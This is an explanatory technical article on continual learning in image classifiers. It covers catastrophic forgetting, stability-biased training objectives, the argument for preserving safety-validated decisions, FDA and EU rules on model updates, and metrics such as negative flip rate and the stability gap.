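# Stability-biased continual learning in classifiers: forgetting, new learning and safe behaviour on new data

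## Training a classifier on one task after another

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which developers fit to labelled examples. Continual learning means training one such model on several datasets in sequence, with little or no access to the earlier ones. Each dataset, with its own inputs and labels, is a task. The network usually becomes less accurate on earlier tasks as it learns new ones, and the size of this drop is called forgetting. Stability-biased training tries to limit forgetting by favouring earlier behaviour over a close fit to the new data. In exchange, the developer accepts that the model may learn the new task less well. *Safety-Oriented Stability Biases for Continual Learning* (Gaurav, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, argues for such a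 bias in classifiers whose decisions people have checked before deployment.

### How a classifier learns

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, one of the datasets covered in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), contains 50,000 images of road signs in 43 classes. A network that classifies these signs takes in an image's pixel values and passes them through layers of arithmetic, in which it multiplies them by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The adjustable numbers are called weights, and θ stands for all of them together. The last layer produces 43 scores, one for each class. An operation called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which are used as predicted probabilities. These might be 0.90 for "stop" and 0.04 for "no entry", with the rest spread over the other 41 classes. The classifier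 outputs the class with the highest probability.

Training starts from random weights and needs a measure of error. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

L(θ) = −log P(correct class),

where P is the probability that the network gives to the true label. A probability of 0.90 yields a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.10 a loss of 2.3, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

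new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ),

with η, the learning rate, setting the length of the step. The developer repeats this over batches of examples, often many thousands of times, and then measures accuracy on validation images that played no part in training. One property of the loss matters for everything that follows. Its gradient contains the factor 1/P(correct class), so, as Gaurav points out, the examples on which the network is most wrong produce by far the strongest updates. When a deployed classifier has to learn something unfamiliar, the new data consist largely of such examples.

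### What a second task does to the first

Suppose that cars on a test drive encounter a stop sign whose design was not in the training images, and the classifier misreads it. Esaki, Koide and Kutsuna (2024), in *One-Shot Domain Incremental Learning*, use this case to explain why a finished model may need an update. The easiest update is to collect pictures of the new sign and continue training on those alone. But the loss is then averaged over only the new pictures, so a training step that improves accuracy on the new sign lowers the loss even if it ruins accuracy on speed limit signs.

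The effect of a step on the old task can be written down. Let L₁ be the loss on the old data and L₂ the loss on the new. To a first approximation, a step of size η down the gradient of L₂ changes L₁ by

−η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂.

A small training step on task 2 also lowers the task 1 loss, L₁, if the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if they point against each other. Ordinary training on task 2 never computes ∇L₁, so it doesn't detect when a step raises L₁. When training on task 1 ends, ∇L₁ is close to zero, so a single small step does little harm. The harm accumulates over many steps as the weights move away from the point where L₁ was low.

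McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that the many small weight changes made for a new task can add up to severe harm to the old one. Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that these changes might mostly cancel each other out in their effect on the old task (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes one of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, and then on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials it was zero.

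Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks meant as models of human memory. The forgetting is called "catastrophic" by comparison with people, who forget a first list of word pairs gradually when they learn a second. The early scoring was strict. According to French, researchers in these studies counted an item as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg later showed that a network that failed this test could often relearn the old items very quickly, so some of the forgetting was shallow. Later work found cases of deeper forgetting, and in 2013 two groups reported that the problem persisted in modern deep networks.

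French blames forgetting on the single set of weights that a network uses for everything it does, which is also what makes these networks useful. He pictures training as movement through a space with one dimension per weight. Learning task 1 takes the network to a point that works for task 1, and learning task 2 then moves it to another point, which may be unsuitable for task 1. This would matter less if the landscape were smooth and predictable, but it has what he calls "weight cliffs", places where a very short move wrecks earlier learning.

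Van de Ven and colleagues show that the same network can learn both tasks if the developer mixes their examples, which rules out the network being too small as the general explanation for forgetting. Training on all tasks' data at once is called joint training, and continual learning methods are usually compared against it. It typically gives the best accuracy across all tasks, but Gaurav notes that the resources it needs grow quickly as tasks accumulate. Companies often retrain from scratch periodically on all their data anyway. They cannot do this if storage limits or privacy rules mean they no longer have the old data, as De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019) observe in *A continual learning survey*.

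### Stability and plasticity

Stability is the degree to which a model keeps its earlier behaviour while it learns something new, and plasticity is the degree to which it can learn a new task. A network with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Plain training on the new data is at the plastic end, and McCloskey and Cohen's adding network is an example of the resulting forgetting. Methods that reduce forgetting often also impair new learning, a trade-off researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma.

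Excess stability is called entrenchment. Gaurav cites work in which patterns introduced early in training shaped the network so strongly that it had trouble learning later ones, even when the later ones were more frequent. A developer who adds a stability bias must therefore balance the risk of forgetting against the risk of entrenchment. The right balance depends on how harmful it is to lose an old decision compared with failing to learn a new one. Research on continual learning has mostly sought good average performance across tasks, but a developer making a safety case for a deployed classifier may need to favour stability much more.

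### Three settings

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends heavily on what the model receives in use. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) separated three settings that earlier experiments had tended to mix, and *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) defined them formally. Its running example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. In the table, X is the set of inputs, C the set of tasks and Y the set of labels within a task.

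| Setting | What changes from task to task | Input at test time | Function to learn | Question about a digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The labels, and usually the inputs | Image and task identity | X × C → Y | Given that it is from the first pair, is it 0 or 1? |
| Domain-incremental | The inputs; the labels stay the same | Image only | X → Y | Is it even or odd? |
| Class-incremental | New labels join the old ones | Image only | X → C × Y | Which of the ten digits is it? |

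The stop sign of unfamiliar design is a domain-incremental problem, because the class "stop" already exists and only the sign's appearance has changed. A sign with a new meaning would be a class-incremental problem, because it would need a 44th class that the classifier must tell apart from the other 43. The problem becomes task-incremental if one network serves two countries and the car's position determines which country's list of signs applies. In all three settings, the training data can arrive in separate tasks with clear boundaries; "task-incremental" means only that the task is known at test time.

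Knowing which task each input belongs to makes the problem much easier. The developer can give each task its own output layer, or even its own network, in which case nothing is forgotten. The remaining question is whether tasks can share what they have in common without using too many resources. In class-incremental learning, at the other extreme, the network has to distinguish between classes that it never saw together in training, and van de Ven and colleagues report that methods that penalise weight changes often do this poorly. De Lange and colleagues compared 11 methods in the task-incremental setting with a separate output layer per task, while agreeing with critics that this arrangement hides the true difficulty of the problem. Images from a car's camera seldom come with a task label, so good task-incremental scores are weak evidence of how well a road-sign classifier will work.

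Domain-incremental updates can also fail badly, even when old data is available. Esaki and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, with all the trucks left out, and then updated it to count trucks as automobiles. Before the update, it was 95.5% accurate on the original images and 69.4% accurate on trucks. After an update with 1,000 truck pictures and 1,000 stored old ones, accuracy rose to 94.1% on trucks and slipped to 94.2% on the original images. When the update used just one truck picture and 1,000 old ones, accuracy fell to 57.7% on trucks and 49.4% on the original images. Adding a penalty on weight changes did not restore accuracy on the original images, which was 46.5%. The failure came from the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using running averages of recent inputs. Repeating the one truck picture had distorted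 those averages, and such a penalty does not protect them because it applies only to weights.

### The two-part objective

The commonest way to build in a stability bias is to add a term to the loss. Write θ₁ for the weights at the end of task 1. Training on task 2 then minimises

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + λ G(θ, θ₁).

L₂ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the new data. G is a penalty that is zero at the old solution and grows as the network moves away from it, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. When λ is zero, this is plain training again, and when λ is very large, the network hardly moves.

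Since the objective is a sum, so is its gradient, and each training step has two components:

change in θ ∝ −∇L₂(θ) − λ ∇G(θ, θ₁).

Gaurav calls the first component the plasticity update and the second the stability update. The simplest penalty is half the squared distance between the new weights θ and the old weights θ₁, G = ½‖θ − θ₁‖². Its stability update, −λ(θ − θ₁), pulls the weights back towards their old values with a strength proportional to the distance. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method of this type, sets the strength of the pull separately for each weight, making it stronger for weights that mattered more to the earlier tasks.

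A model with a single weight shows how the two components settle. Let the old value be 0 and let the new task alone prefer 1, with L₂ = ½(θ − 1)² and G = ½θ². The plasticity update is 1 − θ and the stability update is −λθ. They cancel at

θ = 1/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1 the weight moves half the distance, and at λ = 9 it moves a tenth. Real networks have millions of weights and no such formula, but training still settles where the two pulls balance.

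Gaurav also interprets the objective, by analogy with penalised regression in statistics, as minimising the loss on the new task while keeping G below some limit t. This interpretation is helpful, but choosing λ does not guarantee a particular limit. In the one-weight model, λ = 9 leaves G at 0.005. If the new task's loss were lowest at 10 instead of 1, the weight would move to 1 under the same λ and G would reach 0.5, a hundred times as much. The limit depends on how strongly the new data pull the weight away from its old value, which the developer does not know in advance.

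The spring has a weakness at the very start as well. When training on task 2 begins, θ equals θ₁, the stability update is zero, and the first step follows the new data alone. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) writes the split with a single weighting α,

∇L = α ∇L(plasticity) + (1 − α) ∇L(stability),

which is the same thing up to scale, with (1 − α)/α in the place of λ. Its measurements showed a small stability gradient in the early phase of a new task, when the plasticity gradient dominates and can cause forgetting that the network later partly recovers from. Tests run only at the end of each task miss this dip. For a system that stays in service while it learns, the dip would be a real loss of accuracy.

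The split does not depend on penalising weights. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) derives it for methods that hold on to the network's outputs instead. There the stability gradient for an input x is proportional to

∇f(x; θ)ᵀ (f(x; θ) − o),

where f(x; θ) is the current output and o the output to preserve. The pull vanishes when the two agree, however far the weights have moved in the meantime.

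There are other ways to bias training toward stability. The developer can store some examples from earlier tasks and mix them into the new training data, so that the objective again includes the old loss, or a sample of it. Another method is to freeze part of the network, so that only the remaining weights are trained on the new task. The developer can also set hard limits that keep each weight within a fixed range, however much moving outside it would reduce the new loss.

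## Why a validated classifier is kept close to its earlier behaviour

How strong any of these biases should be depends on how the developer judges an update. Gaurav rejects average accuracy across tasks, the usual standard, for a classifier that was validated before deployment. He argued this in his January 2020 thesis, and a companion paper by Gaurav, Vernekar and colleagues (2020), *Simple Continual Learning Strategies for Safer Classifers*, followed two weeks later at an AI safety workshop.

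Gaurav calls systems "safety-validated" if they passed a safety check before deployment, which is different from scoring well on validation images. A validated decision is a classifier output that somebody checked and accepted.

### The argument from checked decisions

Before deployment, reviewers check how the classifier handles particular inputs and accept the result. Their approval covers one model with one set of weights. An update changes the weights, so it can change any of the decisions they reviewed. Some changes will be corrections and others new errors, and nobody knows which are which until someone checks. Average accuracy doesn't show this, because it counts a correct decision that nobody has reviewed the same as one a reviewer has approved.

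Gaurav concludes that stability should come before plasticity in a safety-critical system, because it may be unacceptable to maintain average performance by replacing certified decisions with ones that are only possibly correct. This assumes that a decision is worth more when people know it to be right. That is plausible for a safety case, which is meant to show what the developer knows about the system, but much less plausible for a photo-sorting app.

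He also makes the stronger claim that a system's calibration may require every prediction to stay the same, "good or bad". Even errors may need to be preserved, because a classifier is often one part of a larger system and engineers adjust the other parts to suit it. Suppose that a road-sign classifier reports "stop" too often, so engineers make the car brake only when the predicted probability of "stop" is above 0.95. An update then removes the false alarms but also lowers the probability for a real stop sign from 0.97 to 0.93. The classifier still identifies the sign correctly and its overall accuracy has risen, but the car no longer brakes for that sign.

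The two claims need different kinds of protection, and Gaurav distinguishes four. The developer can preserve all the predicted probabilities, or preserve them in proportion to the old model's confidence. The developer can also protect only the probability of the correct class, either on every example or mainly on those where the old model was already confident in it, which leaves the model free to correct its mistakes. The last option is enough to keep certified decisions. Gaurav suggests weighting by confidence for networks that engineers have calibrated for safety. In the braking example, this weighting would protect the 0.97 but give little protection to low probabilities, which matter if another component uses them.

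### An update that changes 60 of 1,000 decisions

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 decisions, find 850 of them correct and accept the classifier with its known errors. An update then changes 60 decisions, correcting 50 errors and introducing 10 new ones.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 840 | 10 | 850 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 100 | 150 |
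| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The update raises accuracy from 85% to 89%, which is a clear success by the usual standard. Under Gaurav's standard, however, it also matters that 60 decisions differ from the ones the reviewers accepted, and 10 of these are errors that the old model did not make. Retention, the share of predictions that stay the same, is 94%.

Which standard is better depends on how much harm the errors do. If a new error does c times as much harm as a correction prevents, an update with 50 corrections and 10 new errors reduces total harm as long as c is below 5. New errors may well be more harmful than old ones, because people have had time to work around the old ones, for example by warning drivers or restricting where the car operates. But if the 50 corrections were stop signs that the old model missed, rejecting the update to avoid 10 confused speed limits would be hard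 to justify. Gaurav's argument is best read as a default for cases where the developer cannot tell which decisions changed or how much they matter.

The developer can often find the new errors among the 1,000 reviewed decisions. If the correct labels are on file, a computer can run the updated model on the same images and list all 10 errors within minutes. The loss of validation is more serious for images outside the sample. At the same rates, a million decisions in service would include 60,000 changed ones and 10,000 new errors, and nobody would have reviewed any of them. The loss is also more serious when the original check involved more than comparing outputs with labels, such as test drives or a doctor's judgement of each case.

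### The cost of checking everything again

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, accept that developers in safety-critical settings need to repeat the whole check after every update unless they have a guarantee about the update in advance. They add that this is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or because the developer no longer has access to the training data.

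Reviewing a classifier's decisions can also take a lot of expert time. If each decision takes five minutes, reviewing 1,000 takes about 83 hours, or about 1,000 hours a year for a product updated monthly. Reviewing only the 60 changed decisions would take five hours per update. High retention is useful partly because it allows this shorter review, since a reviewer's verdict on an unchanged decision still stands if the circumstances are the same.

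Good test data is also expensive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, says in guidance on updating them that test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning. It adds that test data should generally come from several other sites and typically represent the patients on whom doctors will use the device. A test set loses some of this independence each time a developer uses its results to choose between versions of an update. Frequent updates can therefore require new images and labels, even if the computation is cheap.

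### What regulators ask of an update

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing an authorised medical device. A 2022 law gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without another submission. Such plans are optional. The current guidance for AI devices is the August 2025 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency issued the first final version in December 2024, and its staff explained that version in a January 2025 webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

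A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. The third assesses benefits and risks. Plans can cover both manual updates and updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. For automatic updates, FDA staff suggest limiting how far the device may change.

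When assessing benefits and risks, the manufacturer compares each modified version with the original, unmodified device. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each lowered accuracy by half a percentage point could all look harmless but together reduce it by five points.

The FDA staff illustrated the policy with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue correctly passed over) stay above set levels. If retraining makes processing 20% faster and performance is statistically equivalent to the original, the manufacturer can release the update without a new submission. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug would require a new submission, because the plan did not include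 that change.

The conditions in this example concern rates, so the retrained system may change its answers on individual images as long as it still meets them. This requirement is weaker than Gaurav's, but it covers part of his concern. Suppose the 1,000 decisions in the table are images, 100 of which show cancer. The old model finds 90 of the cancers and correctly clears 760 of the 900 healthy images. The update removes 50 false alarms but misses 10 more cancers. Accuracy rises by four points, but sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, so a plan that requires at least 88% sensitivity would block the update. If the 10 new errors were false alarms instead, the update would pass.

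Other countries are moving towards the same approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) on 6 August. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, it sets out principles for regulators writing their own rules and lists what a manufacturer's plan should contain. According to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the document covers medical software in general and assumes that planned changes do not alter the product's intended use.

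The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems in any field it covers. These systems undergo a conformity assessment to establish whether they meet the Act's requirements. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the current user continues to use the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation.

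Recital 128 describes these learning systems as ones that adapt automatically, so the exception less clearly helps a developer who retrains a classifier by hand. The FDA's plans explicitly cover both automatic and manual changes. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

Under both regimes, a developer can avoid a new assessment by defining the permitted changes beforehand. Stability-biased training could help an update stay within those limits, but the developer would still have to measure whether it did.

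### Where the argument is weak

The reviewers in the example checked 1,000 images, and a classifier in service may process millions. Almost none of its decisions are "validated" in the sense that a person looked at them. What the check really provides for the rest is an estimate of how often the classifier errs. This weakens the language of trading away certified decisions, but there is still a good reason to limit change. The updated model can be wrong only on inputs where the old model was wrong or where the decision has changed. Therefore

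new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of changed decisions.

If the old model's error rate is 15% and the update changes 6% of decisions, the new error rate is at most 21%. The update's actual error rate was 11%, so this limit is a poor guarantee. If only 0.5% of decisions change, the limit is 15.5%, and most of the original evidence still applies. The developer can estimate the share of changed decisions without labels by running both models on recent images and counting disagreements.

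The estimate has limits. If the two models agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the true share of changed decisions could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. With a share that large, a sample of this size would contain no changed decisions about one time in twenty. A small overall share can also hide a serious failure in a rare class. If stop signs make up 0.5% of the images, an update could change the classifier's answer on every one of them without exceeding a limit of 0.5%. The estimate also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues account for the finite sample in their formal certificates, which a later section explains.

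A model that keeps its earlier behaviour also keeps its errors. In the example, a developer who insisted on full retention would keep all 150 errors. Gaurav's fourth option addresses this in principle because it mainly protects correct decisions, but one set of weights produces all the decisions, so holding the weights in place for the 850 correct ones can also obstruct some of the corrections. The calibration claim adds to the difficulty because it is an argument for keeping the errors deliberately. In the braking example, however, the engineers could eventually correct the classifier's false alarms, reset the threshold and test the two together. The calibration claim is therefore a reason to revalidate the larger system when the classifier changes, and to keep every prediction fixed only until somebody can do so.

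Some decisions were right when reviewers checked them but have since become wrong. A country may change the meaning of a sign, or a developer may redefine a class, as Esaki and colleagues did when they made trucks count as automobiles. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues list changing inputs, newly discovered vulnerabilities and new regulations among the reasons models in critical use need regular updates. For the affected decisions, a stability penalty pulls the model towards an answer that is now false, and raising λ strengthens that pull. The developer can remove those decisions from the protected set, have people check their replacements, and keep protecting the rest. This works only if someone notices that the correct answer has changed, because the penalty cannot detect this.

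### Leaving the model alone, or starting again

If stability always came first, the best update would be to leave the model unchanged. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe update mechanism as one that keeps the model's expected score on a chosen measure of failure, such as its error rate on the old task, at or below a limit δ, whatever new data the mechanism receives. A mechanism that never changes the weights satisfies this definition, provided the original model was within the limit. The definition places no requirement on the new task, so a car that misreads a stop sign of unfamiliar design could keep misreading it indefinitely.

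Gaurav's argument therefore also depends on some new learning being necessary, which isn't always the case. If the new sign is rare and a human driver is in control, or if the operator can keep the car off roads where the sign appears, leaving the classifier alone may be the safest choice until a full review is possible. The case for an update gets stronger as the unfamiliar input becomes more common or more dangerous, but a high retention score doesn't show when an update is needed.

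At the other extreme, the developer can retrain on all the old and new data and repeat the full validation. Few options are better when the data and reviewers are available, because this combines the accuracy of joint training with a check of the model that will go into service. However, it is costly, and a network retrained from random weights is not constrained to match the old one's individual decisions. It may be better on average and still produce many negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

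A stability-biased update lies between these extremes. It is most attractive when the new material is limited, a full review is expensive and the old training data is gone. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that penalties on weight changes, stored examples and frozen weights come with no formal guarantee against forgetting, so developers who rely on them still have to revalidate. But the bias can reduce the number of changes they have to examine. If it reduced the changed decisions in the example from 60 to 20, the experts would save more than three hours of review per update, and the largest possible rise in the error rate would fall from six percentage points to two, but some of the 50 corrections would be lost.

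## How forgetting, retention and new learning are measured

To find out what a stability bias has achieved and what it has cost, a developer tests the model on every task so far each time training on a task ends. The results form the accuracy matrix, whose entry a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The test images must have played no part in training. An invented sequence of three tasks might give these percentages:

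| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | | |
| After task 2 | 85 | 90 | |
| After task 3 | 80 | 84 | 88 |

The diagonal shows the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it, and the bottom row shows the accuracy on each task at the end of training. The mean of the bottom row is the final average accuracy, which is usually the main figure reported. Here it is (80 + 84 + 88)/3 = 84%. A model that reached 84% on each of the three tasks and stayed there would have the same final average without any forgetting.

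Forgetting is the accuracy the model has lost on a task since learning it. It comes to 15 points on task 1 and 6 points on task 2, a mean of 10.5. Task 3 doesn't count, because no later training has had a chance to disturb it. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure the loss from the best earlier score:

forgetting on task j after task k = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), with l running over the tasks before k.

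In the example, the best score on each task is also the earliest one. But the choice of baseline matters when training on a later task improves accuracy on an earlier one. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a task on which accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as training proceeds. Forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the best score and 0.2 when measured from the earliest. For a validated classifier, the natural baseline is the score of the version the reviewers accepted, whether or not it was the best.

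Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. When the earliest scores are the baseline, it equals mean forgetting with the sign reversed, which is −10.5 points in the example. A positive value means that training on new tasks improved scores on the old ones.

A frozen model forgets nothing, so a forgetting score has to be reported alongside a score for new learning. Chaudhry and colleagues propose intransigence, which measures a model's inability to learn a new task. They train a reference model jointly on all the data up to task k, then subtract the sequential model's accuracy on task k from the reference model's. If the reference model reached 92% on task 3 and the sequential model 88%, intransigence would be 4 points. Training the reference model requires the old data, which the developer may no longer have. Chaudhry and colleagues accept an approximate reference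 where joint training takes too much compute.

### Two meanings of stability

Some researchers combine old and new learning in a single number. Bhat, Niesten and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*, define stability as the mean final accuracy on the earlier tasks, (80 + 84)/2 = 82%. Plasticity is the mean of the diagonal, (95 + 90 + 88)/3 = 91%. They combine the two in a harmonic mean:

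2 × 82 × 91 / (82 + 91) = 86.3%.

A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two values, so high plasticity cannot make up for very poor stability. Bhat and colleagues report an example on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which they divided into five tasks. A method that replays stored examples had a plasticity of 82.4% but a stability of 12.9%, for a combined score of 22.3. Their own method, which reserves some weights for each task, had a lower plasticity of 64.2% but a much higher stability of 51.8%, for a combined score of 57.4.

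Vahedifar and Zhang (2025), in *No Forgetting Learning*, also take the harmonic mean of "stability" and "plasticity" but define both differently. Their stability is 100% minus mean forgetting, or 89.5% in the example. Their plasticity is the share of the possible improvement that training on a new task achieves:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

Suppose the model already scored 50% on tasks 2 and 3 before training on them. Training then closed 80% of the gap on task 2 and 76% on task 3, a mean of 78%. The combined score is 83.4%, compared with 86.3% under Bhat and colleagues' definitions.

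The two definitions can rank models in opposite orders. A model that learned an old task to 60% and stayed there has a stability of 60% under Bhat and colleagues' definition and 100% under Vahedifar and Zhang's. One that learned the task to 95% and fell to 62% scores 62% and 67%. Bhat and colleagues' definition therefore ranks the second model as more stable, although it lost a third of its accuracy. Vahedifar and Zhang's definition is closer to the idea of keeping earlier behaviour, but a model that never learned anything scores 100% on it. Both combined scores also give old and new learning equal weight, which conflicts with Gaurav's argument about checked decisions.

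### Counting changes in single decisions

Accuracy on a task can stay the same while the model gets different images right. Retention, the share of predictions that an update leaves unchanged, captures this, but it counts a corrected error and a new error alike. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, separate the two. For N test inputs,

negative flip rate (NFR) = (inputs right before and wrong after) / N,

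positive flip rate (PFR) = (inputs wrong before and right after) / N.

In the earlier example of 1,000 reviewed decisions, the NFR was 1%, the PFR 5% and retention 94%. These rates don't always add up to 100%, because a prediction can also change from one wrong class to another.

An update takes away the negative flips from the old accuracy and adds the positive ones:

new accuracy = old accuracy − NFR + PFR.

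Forgetting is the old accuracy minus the new, so

forgetting = NFR − PFR.

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, derive this identity for successive versions of a model. It holds when the old model in the comparison is also the baseline for forgetting. They illustrate it with two updates that have equal forgetting but different numbers of negative flips. The same thing happens in this larger example, where the old model gets 100 of 125 test images right:

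| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Newly wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Newly right | 0 | 20 |
| Right after the update | 90 | 90 |
| NFR | 8% | 24% |
| PFR | 0% | 16% |
| Forgetting | 8 points | 8 points |
| Retention | at most 92% | at most 60% |

Both updates leave 35 errors. The reviewers already knew about 25 of the errors left by update A, but only 5 of those left by update B. The accuracy matrix is the same for both updates, although update A produces 10 flips and update B produces 50.

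Many flips occur even without new data. Yan and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If the flips were equally common in both directions, replacing one network with the other would produce an NFR of 5.2%, or 52 new errors per 1,000 images, with no change in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early deep network, with one of these much more accurate networks still produced an NFR of about 3%. According to *ELODI* (2022), negative flips typically include both high-confidence mistakes by the new model and borderline cases, so a confidence threshold would not catch them all.

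The NFR cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare across datasets of different difficulty. Yan and colleagues therefore divide it by the rate that would result if the two models' errors were unrelated:

relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate].

In one experiment, two training runs of the same model had error rates of about 30%, so unrelated errors would have produced a negative flip rate (NFR) of about 21%. The actual NFR was 6.4%, which is 30% of that figure. This ratio, the relative NFR, is useful for comparing methods but is a poor safety limit, because it falls if the new model becomes less accurate while the number of negative flips stays the same.

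Flip rates also depend on which two versions the developer compares. Ghiani and colleagues compare each version with the one just before it. Their backward score averages the NFR over earlier data, and their forward score averages it over current and future data, to show whether an update has damaged performance on inputs still to come. If the approved model classifies an input correctly and the first update introduces an error, that error does not add to the second update's NFR, because the previous version already made it. A comparison with the approved model would count the error at every update until it was corrected.

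### The dip during training

The accuracy matrix does not show the temporary dip on old tasks at the start of a new one. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* calls this dip the stability gap. Its experiments tested the network after every training step. In one, a network learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks of five classes each, while replaying stored examples from earlier tasks. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%. For each earlier task, the researchers also recorded the lowest accuracy at any step after the network had learned it. The mean of these lows, called the average minimum accuracy, was 0.5%, so the network had at some point misclassified nearly every image of a typical old task. Accuracy fell quickly, with the largest drop within ten consecutive tests averaging 56.6 points. Testing only every 1,000 steps missed some of the lowest points and gave an average minimum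 of 3.6%.

The dip deepens as tasks become less alike. In a second experiment, the network learned handwritten digits at three successive rotations and could store 1,000 examples. When the researchers increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. The dip also appeared with EWC and with methods that preserve the old outputs or restrict the direction of each training step.

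Accuracy on old tasks can drop when a new task begins, even if training still includes all the old data. In *I Fought the Low*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Zhankov (2025) trained a small network on rotated digits with full access to the earlier tasks' data. Accuracy on the first task still dropped by 11.7 points when the second began, although average accuracy ended at 97.6%. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar drops under joint training in systems that learn by trial and error. These results suggest that a better stability penalty would not be enough to prevent the drops, since joint training already includes the full loss on the old tasks.

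*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) attributes the gap to the path that training takes. Training starts from a good solution for the old tasks, but ordinary gradient steps pass through a region of high loss on those tasks before they reach a solution that suits all tasks. Other research suggests that a path with low loss throughout also exists. If so, a different optimization method could avoid the high-loss region.

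Much of the damage seems to occur in the last layer. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five tasks. They classified the test images with the network's output layer, and also without it, by assigning each image to the class with the closest average internal representation. As a share of the accuracy before the new task, the dip was 54.0% with the output layer and 13.9% with the class averages. The 13.9% is a best case, because the averages came from all the old training data. With averages from 2,000 stored images, the dip was 23.9%. They tested only after each full pass through the training data, so the true low points may have been deeper.

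### Scoring the worst moment

*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* also proposes a worst-case accuracy, which replaces the final scores on old tasks with their lowest scores. Suppose that in the three-task example accuracy on task 1 had briefly dropped to 60% and on task 2 to 70%. The average minimum is 65%, and the worst-case accuracy is

⅓ × 88 + ⅔ × 65 = 72.7%,

compared with a final average of 84%. The worst-case figure can never be higher than the final average.

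Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, object that the earlier scores measure a drop only against the same model's best performance, which makes different models hard to compare. This objection applies less to the average minimum, which is a plain accuracy, than to scores for the size of a drop. They instead divide the model's accuracy on old data by that of a jointly trained model at every step and average the ratios. They used this score on a larger problem, where a network already able to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes learned 365 kinds of places in five sessions of 600 steps. With ordinary replay of old examples, accuracy on the old classes fell steeply at first and never fully recovered.

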